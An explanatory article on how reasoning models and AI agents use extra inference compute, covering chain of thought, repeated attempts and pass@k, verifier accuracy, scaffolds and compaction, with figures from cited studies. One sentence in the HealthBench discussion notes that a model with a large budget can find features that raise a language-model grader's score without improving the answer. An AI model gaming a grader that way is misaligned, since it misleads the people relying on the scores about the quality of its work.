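# AI agents for research and software work, and whether longer reasoning can replace new capability

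## What are reasoning models and agents, and what could thinking time replace?

Large language models are the computer programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Since about 2024, they have also done long pieces of work with little human help, first in software and then in research. Developers made this possible by training models to reason at length in writing before answering, and by building programs that call a model repeatedly, give it tools and show it the results. Both methods use far more computation on a task than a quick reply does, which raises the question of whether extra thinking time can achieve what would otherwise require a better model.

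A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it produces a likely next token, appends it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested models with context windows of 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words) or more.

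Training compute is the computation used to make a model. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to reason at length or to act. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses while working on a task. Unlike training compute, which is used once, inference compute is needed for every task, and the user can often choose how much to use.

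### One failing test

Suppose a calendar program has a bug. Its repository, the folder that holds its source code, includes a test that adds one month to January 31 and expects February 28. The program returns March 3, so the test fails.

A programmer could paste the faulty function and the error message into a reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate thought before it answers. The model might write several thousand tokens in which it works out that the function adds 31 days whatever the month, drafts a fix, finds that the fix fails in leap years and drafts another. Then it returns one corrected function and stops. If the real cause is in a file that the programmer didn't paste, the model can only guess at that file's contents, however long it reasons.

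An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next until it stops. In this example, the agent has access to the whole repository. It opens the failing calendar test, searches for the function, edits it and runs all the tests. The calendar test now passes, but an invoicing test fails because the invoicing code relied on the old behavior. The agent changes that code, runs all the tests again and stops once they pass. The complete record of the attempt is called its trajectory. The tests act as a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer.

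The model produces only text, so it can't open a file. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns a line of that text into a command, runs the command and puts the output into the next prompt. In their graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and summarize the arrangement as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

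Today's agents usually run on reasoning models, so the thinking happens between tool calls. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens in each call to the model and between 5 and 30 million tokens in total over a whole trajectory, depending on the benchmark. "Thinking time" in an agent therefore includes both how long the model reasons before each action and how many actions it can take.

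### How agents came to work

The first step toward reasoning models was a way of writing prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a handful of solved problems, usually eight, before the question and showed the steps in each solution. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school-level word problems. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more, and smaller models wrote fluent chains of steps that made no sense.

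In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning steps help only because each extra token gives the model a bit more computation. They had the model print a row of dots before its answer, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters. Scores were about the same as without any steps, which suggests that, at least in those models, extra tokens had to contain some reasoning to help.

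In the spring of 2023, people tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent by calling it in a loop. The best-known programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, had GPT-4 write a to-do list and then take the items one at a time, though the original version of BabyAGI didn't carry out the steps it proposed (Fortune, 2023). Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list but lost focus. One early reviewer found that BabyAGI kept changing task one instead of moving on to task two. The article attributes these failures to compounding errors. A model that has learned only by imitating human text has seen few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, so one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where another is more likely.

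*GAIA* (2023) measured this failure with a benchmark of 466 questions that people find easy but slow, such as looking up the enrollment of a particular clinical trial. On the middle level of difficulty, AutoGPT took nearly 12 minutes a question and got 0.4% right, while GPT-4 without any loop took about nine seconds and got 2.6%. Human annotators got 92%. The longer run didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it. The scaffold was partly responsible, because GPT-4 reached 9.7% on the same level with tools that the researchers picked by hand. On the hardest level, all of these AI systems scored zero. Two years later, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 64.8% of GAIA's public validation questions right. That agent had both a better model and a different scaffold, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone.

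The change in between came mostly from training. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. OpenAI's plots showed that o1's accuracy rose with more computation, both in training and in thinking time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 along with a paper on how it had trained the model. According to Understanding AI, DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check, and the model's responses grew longer as training went on. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They still disagree about whether it gives a model new ability or draws out what the base model already had.

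o1 also set off large hopes for thinking time. Its developers wanted later versions "to think for hours, days, even weeks", as OpenAI's Noam Brown put it on release day in a post that LifeArchitect's page *o1* (2024) reproduces. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge went further and wrote that models no longer need to grow to become smarter: "you give them more time to think and that suffices." That is the substitution idea at full strength, and it runs together several claims that can come apart.

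### Three claims about thinking time

P(t, m, b) is the probability that model m solves task t in one attempt with a budget of b tokens, the most it may use on that attempt. *LLM Complexity* (2026) defines accuracy similarly, as the expected share of correct answers for a given kind of problem, problem size and budget. In its experiment, a model writes one reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens. The experimenters cut the trace off at a series of points from 1,000 tokens upward and ask for an answer from each partial trace. Since every partial trace comes from the same attempt, a difference in accuracy between two budgets reflects the added reasoning rather than chance variation between attempts.

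With agents, the scaffold has to stay fixed too. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports on a scaffold that prompted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to stop and report difficulties. With the same model and reasoning setting, the agent used more tokens than before in every comparison on two sets of puzzle environments. Scores also rose on one of the two sets. The extra thinking may have raised them, but success may also have increased token use, because an agent that gets past one level of a game goes on to use tokens on the next.

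With model, budget and scaffold pinned down, the substitution idea splits into these claims:

- (a) More thinking makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already solve.
- (b) A weaker model with a large budget matches a stronger model with a small one.
- (c) More thinking solves tasks that the model never solved before.

The success rates below are invented. The date bug is the failing test from earlier, and the storage rewrite is a much harder job in the same repository.

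| Task | Model | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date bug | Weaker | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Date bug | Stronger | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Storage rewrite | Weaker | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Storage rewrite | Stronger | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The first row fits (a), which predicts that a model that sometimes fixes the bug will fix it more often as its budget grows. A row that stayed flat below 100%, or fell, would be evidence against (a). o1's results on AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, are a real example. The model got 74% of the problems right with one answer each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

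For (b), the comparison is between models. The weaker model with a million tokens (85%) does slightly better than the stronger one with ten thousand (80%), so the claim holds for the date bug, at up to a hundred times the tokens. Using the weaker model this way saves money only if the stronger model's tokens cost more than a hundred times as much. The claim would fail if the weaker model leveled off at, say, 70% no matter how many tokens it got. Results in OpenAI's announcement are weak evidence of such a ceiling. GPT-4o, the older model without the reasoning training, went from 9% on AIME with one answer to only 13% with a majority vote among 64, while o1 got 74% with one answer. But voting is only one way to use extra tokens, and it can't help when the right answer turns up rarely. Each of o1's answers also already contained a lot of thinking, so the comparison didn't match the two models'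 token budgets.

Claim (c) seems to be there in the last row, where the stronger model goes from nothing to 30%. This is the claim that is hardest to establish, because a measured zero is not a real zero. Five failures in five attempts are compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with a true success rate as high as 45%. And small rates add up over retries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is

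pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the stronger model's true success rate on the storage rewrite is 3.5% at 100,000 tokens. Ten separate attempts would use a million tokens in total and have about a 30% chance of at least one success, the same as the single long attempt in the table. If tests can pick out the successful attempt, the larger budget has added no new capability. The model could already do the rewrite, but rarely, and more tokens gave it more chances. Ruling out a 3.5% rate would take about 84 failures in a row at 100,000 tokens. Success at a large budget therefore supports (c) only if a great many smaller attempts, using at least as many tokens in total, have all failed.

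The two are easy to confuse in programming contests. OpenAI ran a model derived from o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. The extra points came from more tries, with the contest's grader identifying the good ones, rather than from greater ability. The right programs were already among those the model could write, so this is an example of (a) in which the verifier checked thousands of attempts per problem.

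McFadyen and colleagues make a useful distinction between reach, which is the set of tasks a model can solve at all, reliability, which is how often it solves them, and efficiency, which is how many tokens it needs. To exclude lucky one-offs, they count a task as within reach only after at least two independent successes. In these terms, (a) is about reliability, (c) is about reach, and (b) is about the exchange rate between models. Among models released between April 2025 and April 2026, they found that later ones had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five, while token savings were less consistent. I think this makes substitution fairly hard, because thinking time would have to extend reach as well as raise reliability to stand in for a newer model.

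People often ask whether longer thinking gives "qualitatively better" results. For a task with a clear right answer, the phrase should mean (c). A research plan or the overall design of a large program has no test to pass, so there the phrase means an answer that competent judges prefer, and a grade has to replace the yes-or-no success in P(t, m, b). In HealthBench, one of the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used, physicians wrote a scoring guide for each medical conversation, and a second language model grades the replies against it. A rising grade is evidence of better answers only to the extent that the guide and the grader are reliable, and a model with a large budget has more time to find features that raise the grade without improving the answer.

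## How does a model use extra thinking time on one answer?

A model can use extra inference compute on one answer in two ways. In serial scaling, it writes one longer chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts, and a rule then picks one result or combines them. In theory, a long chain can carry out calculations that no short one can, while separate attempts mostly give a model more chances to do what it can already do.

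### One longer chain of thought

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The resulting reasoning looks a lot like scratch work. For example, the model working on the date bug dropped a fix that failed in leap years. Everything the model has written so far stays in its context window, so later steps can use its partial results and the mistakes it has caught.

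Users can usually control how long a model thinks through an effort setting. GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) reports that Google began offering Low, Medium and High thinking levels in its Gemini app in October 2026. OpenAI calls its version reasoning effort, and for GPT-5.6 it published a curve of results across effort levels instead of a single score. The benchmark tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, again gave one score per test, the highest at any effort level, so readers can't tell from them how much thinking each score took.

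Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a cruder control called budget forcing while looking for the simplest way to make a model improve with thinking time, as o1 did. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model without reasoning training, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, marks the end of its thinking with a special token. To shorten the thinking, software inserts that token early, and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the token and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After "Wait", it rereads the question, spells out the word again and finds three.

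On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME exam, budget forcing raised the score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gain leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The training had a much larger effect, raising Qwen's score from 27% to 50%. Budget forcing has since been used with images as well as text. In *UniT* (2026), whenever an image model is about to stop early, software adds "Let's edit the image" to make it keep revising its picture.

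Muennighoff and colleagues also tried asking the model for a given length. The model couldn't keep to a token limit because it couldn't count its tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps. A general instruction to think for a long time worked to some extent.

In another test, researchers resampled until the model produced an answer under a length limit, and tighter limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that short reasoning traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. A long trace can therefore be a sign of difficulty, so comparing naturally short traces with naturally long ones won't show what additional thinking does.

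### Why written steps add power

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works from the results of the layers below it. The model can do many calculations at once within a layer, but the number it can do one after another before producing the next token depends on the number of layers, which doesn't increase for harder questions.

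Suppose a model is given five cups in a row and a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five, and must work out where each cup ends up. A person would apply the shuffles in order. Combining neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes fewer rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it should fail on a long enough list.

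A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps, because each step gives it another pass through its layers. Once it has written the arrangement after the first shuffle, that text goes back in at the bottom layer, and the model can use all its layers for the second shuffle.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a model gains from extra thinking time on an input of n tokens.

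| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with very little memory |
| Proportional to n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

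More generally, if CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t tokens, and t is at least n, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. The left half means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right half sets a ceiling. If a problem needs more than about t² + n² steps of computation, no transformer of fixed size can solve it in general by writing t tokens, however good its training. A token budget can be too small in principle, then, and this is the best theoretical support for claim (c), that more thinking can solve tasks the model never solved before.

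The left half relies on a somewhat idealized transformer. Its attention mechanism, which looks up earlier tokens, has to average equally over the tokens it selects and ignore all others. One of its normalization steps differs slightly from the usual design, and the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without writing also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. This conjecture is standard in complexity theory, but the paper doesn't prove it.

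*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of bits per number, which is closer to real hardware. A transformer of this kind that answers immediately can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that excludes even checking whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. For this kind of transformer, the limit on the cups example doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The model looks up the two earlier values that the gate needs, combines them and writes the result. This also explains why a row of dots didn't help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, since a dot doesn't record a result that the model can use in later steps.

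Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing. With written steps, even models with few layers did well. Models trained on the intermediate arrangements as extra labels, but unable to write them down and use them, still couldn't solve the task well, so the arrangements did more than give the model extra material to learn from.

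None of this shows that a trained model will find the right steps. The researchers prove that suitable parameter settings for a transformer exist by choosing them by hand to run a procedure they already know. Li and colleagues also allow a different model for each input length. In their experiments, they supplied the correct chain of steps for every training example and tested whether the model could predict each token given the correct chain up to that point. No such chain is available for an open research question. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results "do not directly imply transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively".

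Errors also accumulate over long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step wrong one time in a thousand and never checks its work, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Long chains therefore need self-checking to achieve their theoretical power.

### Several attempts at once

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different attempts. The simplest way to combine them is to take the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong ones, a vote will almost always succeed. But if 20% are right and 30% give the same wrong answer, adding more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

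Another method, best-of-N, scores each of N finished answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scorer may be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a second language model, or a reward model, which is trained to rate answers.

Tree search scores attempts before they are complete. In REBASE, a reward model rates each partial solution, and the search drops weak branches and continues the promising ones. The method is partly serial, because each branch builds on earlier steps, and partly parallel, because each branch is compared with the others. When Muennighoff and colleagues added REBASE to s1-32B, with 16 attempts per problem, accuracy rose faster with extra computation than under majority voting. REBASE also did better than lengthening a single chain. With a limit of 512 steps, the single chain overran the context window on 12 of the 30 problems.

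Muennighoff and colleagues had expected serial scaling to be more effective than parallel scaling, and they cite a comparison in which majority votes among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen never matched s1-32B. But s1-32B had also received the extra training, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of serial thinking. The theory gives a better reason to expect serial thinking to have an advantage on some problems, because even if a model samples a thousand immediate answers to the cup problem, it computes each one with the same short stack of layers.

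Some commercial products run several lines of thought at once. Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses in parallel (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). According to Google's description of the previous version, reproduced in Trade The News' *Launches Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Ultra subscribers* (2025), the model generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. In a vote, by contrast, attempts never influence each other. A research model closely related to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reasoned for hours and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The consumer version spent less time reasoning, so it responded faster, and it reached bronze level, TechTarget reports.

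In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking level. The two differ in model version as well as mode, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of parallel thinking. OpenAI sells a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, but at launch it announced who could use it, not how it works. OpenAI had described GPT-5's Pro version as its ordinary reasoning model with parallel computation switched on. These descriptions don't specify how many attempts run or what chooses among them.

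### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks, so it can hide large differences between tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The model succeeds 2% of the time on five of them and never on the other five.

| Attempts per task | Five tasks with p = 0.02 | Five tasks with p = 0 | Benchmark average |
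|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 0% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average rises from 1% to 32% without any gain in ability, because the model has solved only tasks that it could already solve occasionally. The average never goes above 50%. Applying the formula to the 1% average alone would wrongly predict about 40% after 50 attempts and 99% after 500.

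SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Sol's score with four attempts was therefore still well below Astra's with one. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. The much lower actual score suggests that Sol's failures are concentrated in tasks it rarely or never solves.

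In practice nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Suppose they make N attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The obvious approach is to put c/N into the formula in place of p, but this gives results that are too low on average when k is greater than 1. The standard estimator, from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues, avoids that bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

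where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The obvious approach gives 41%. The estimator works only for k up to N, and it returns zero for any task on which all N attempts failed.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

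In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts could improve results, using models that predate reasoning models. They distinguished coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, which is how often one can pick out a right attempt from all those made.

Repeated attempts greatly raised coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, an agent running on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same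 scaffold solved 26.7% for $51.

The title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type any given text if they had forever. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, will solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. So p is hardly ever exactly zero, and the zeros in the ten-task example stand for rates too small to matter. "Never solved before" has to mean never solved within any budget that someone could afford. Pythia, a family of older models with little training on code, came close to zero in this practical sense. None of its eight models solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

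For most other models, Brown and colleagues found that the curve exp(ak^b) fits coverage fairly well, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. For coverage to rise with k and stay below 100%, both constants must be negative, and the curve then approaches 100% as k grows. Extending the curve therefore assumes that the model would eventually solve every task, so it isn't evidence that the model would solve the tasks it has always failed.

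The bottleneck was picking out the correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select the correct answers using majority voting, a reward model and a combination of the two. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, so someone who didn't already know the answers would still have ended up with the right one less than half the time. Majority voting can't find a correct answer that rarely appears, and the reward model wasn't good enough to find it either.

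High coverage can also come partly from luck. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) tested nine models five times on each question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o rose from 48% on an average attempt to 74%, close to the 78% that the best reasoning model averaged. But each GPQA question has four answer options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. On logic puzzles where a lucky guess is much less likely, GPT-4o rose from 13% to only 35%, while the best reasoning model averaged 96%.

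Balachandran and colleagues also tested a serial method, in which a model criticizes its own wrong answer and tries again. The critic could see the correct answer but wasn't allowed to reveal it. Like best-of-five with a perfect judge, this test indicates what a model might do with ideal feedback, which a user with an unsolved problem doesn't have.

Automatic checks can close the gap between coverage and precision, but only if they are accurate. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. Unit tests check a program only on the cases they include, and they can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. Of 122 programming-contest problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

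Wrongly accepted answers matter more when right answers are rarer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the tests accept every right program along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 right programs and 100 wrong ones will pass, so a program that passes has a 9% chance of being right. A million attempts would produce more of both, but the chance would still be 9%.

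## How does a scaffold turn model calls into a long piece of work?

A scaffold lets a model run tests partway through a single attempt, read what failed and fix it. When a model instead makes thousands of separate attempts, the tests are used only at the end, to sort the finished programs. The scaffold also controls what the model reads before each step, which can determine whether a job of several hundred steps gets finished.

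### The loop

Most agents follow the ReAct pattern (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Fan, Zhang and colleagues built a small scaffold of this type for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026).

Before each turn, the scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool and the history so far. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The scaffold carries out the call in an isolated copy of the project, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. It also ends if it reaches a fixed step limit, which Fan and colleagues set at 300.

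If a command fails, the model gets the error message like any other result and can respond to it. Models sometimes keep repeating the same failing command, so the scaffold sends a reminder to change approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so each prompt has to include the history again. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is about 200,000 tokens long, and the hundred prompts total about 10 million. Providers usually charge much less for text the model has already processed, which keeps the cost manageable. The context window is a stricter limit, because a model with a 200,000-token window can't take another turn at that point until the scaffold removes some of the history.

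### One long task

Suppose the calendar program from earlier sometimes loses an event when two people save at the same moment. It keeps all its data in one file and overwrites the whole file on every save. The cure is the storage rewrite, which moves the data into a database. An agent might do the job like this:

1. It writes a short script that saves two events at once, and one of them disappears. It turns the script into a test, which fails for now.
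2. It writes a plan with the main stages of the work and saves it outside the conversation.
3. It starts a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, and asks it to find every place where the program uses the old file. The subagent reads 60 files and returns a list of 14 places. Only the list enters the main agent's history.
4. It writes the new storage code. An automatic check after the edit reports a misspelled variable, which it corrects before running any tests.
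5. It switches over the first five places, running the tests after each one. They pass, so it saves this version of the code as a checkpoint.
6. The history is now close to filling the context window. The scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.
7. After the ninth place, a test shows repeating events an hour late. The first fix breaks another test. The agent returns to the last good version, finds that the new code drops the time zone, and corrects that instead.
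8. With all 14 places done, it copies the old data across, compares the number of events before and after, runs every test and stops.

These steps roughly follow the usual order of software repair. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes that order as reproducing the bug, locating the fault, searching for related code, writing a patch and validating it. Here, though, the model chose the order and could go back when step 7 went wrong.

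Compaction always loses something, so the scaffold needs rules for what to remove. In the most economical version that Fan and colleagues tested, the scaffold always keeps the original task and the latest turns word for word. Once the history takes up 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces bulky old tool outputs with short placeholders. If the history still reaches 85%, a separate call to the same model summarizes the oldest part. The scaffold stores the plan separately from the history and attaches it to every prompt, so compaction can't delete it.

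Fan and colleagues also tried saving the deleted outputs and giving the model a tool to retrieve them. In more than half of the settings where it was available, the models never used this tool, and it didn't improve accuracy. This may be because an agent can often open the file again.

### Why length is hard

Errors build up over an agent's steps just as they do over a long chain of reasoning. If each step succeeds with probability s and the agent never corrects an error, all n steps of a job succeed with probability

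s^n.

With s = 0.99, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time. With s = 0.999, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(s).

This gives 69 steps for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and 693 for one that does so 99.9% of the time. The two would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, but the second can do jobs ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that such gains look small on short questions when they can make a large difference to long tasks.

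Agents do correct errors, and the formula doesn't hold when they do. Suppose the tests catch nine errors in ten, and the agent repeats each failed step with the same 99% chance of success. About one step in 1,000 then leaves an error, instead of one in 100, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time without any improvement in the model.

Checking often also helps. If the only test comes after step 100 and the agent starts over whenever it fails, the job takes about 273 steps on average. With a reliable test every 10 steps and a return to the last good version after each failure, it takes about 111.

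These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent can undo them. An agent that has misread the task may well misread it again on the second try, and any tests it wrote will contain the same misreading. The agent also can't undo some errors even if a test catches them, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether s stays constant over a long task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

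Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing amount of text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but even they got that turn wrong more often as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, which in a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

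Switching on reasoning stopped earlier errors from lowering the accuracy of Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer rather than for continuing the text plausibly. It may also be because these models discard their reasoning from earlier turns and so work out each new turn afresh.

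Deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, while telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. So compaction might improve results as well as save space, if it removes old mistakes. But it could also do harm, because a summary that records a wrong conclusion as fact will carry it into every later step.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up the values of more than a handful of words. R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model in the September 2025 test, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Majority voting among several attempts helped only slightly.

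Adding numbers is very different from rewriting a storage system, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and several plans might work. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

Fan and colleagues kept the basic loop fixed and changed one part of the scaffold at a time, using four openly available models and two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports that people checked for fairness, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent does from a command line.

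Compaction helped most when the context window was small. Averaged over the four models, it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed by 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window, because most runs then fitted without it. With the smaller window and no compaction, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, fixed only 6.4% of the bugs, while Nemotron-3 30B, with about a twentieth as many parameters, fixed 9.4%. Any of the four kinds of compaction raised the larger model above 50%.

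The next table gives results on SWE-bench Verified with the 128,000-token window and compaction on. The full scaffold has a planning tool and ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. In the last column, the model has to do all its file work by typing commands.

| Model | Full scaffold | No planning tool | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
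| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Without the planning tool, 69% of the smallest model's runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 28% with the tool. For the two strongest models, planning hardly changed the success rate but cut the cost by about 30%, mostly because they spent fewer turns rechecking finished work. Nemotron-3 550B did best with only a command line, at less than half the cost of the full scaffold. With only a command line, Mistral's model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained almost 7 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line anyway.

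With a large context window, the model mattered more than the scaffold. The Nemotron models' scores were 41 points apart in the full scaffold, while the largest model's score varied by less than four points across scaffolds.

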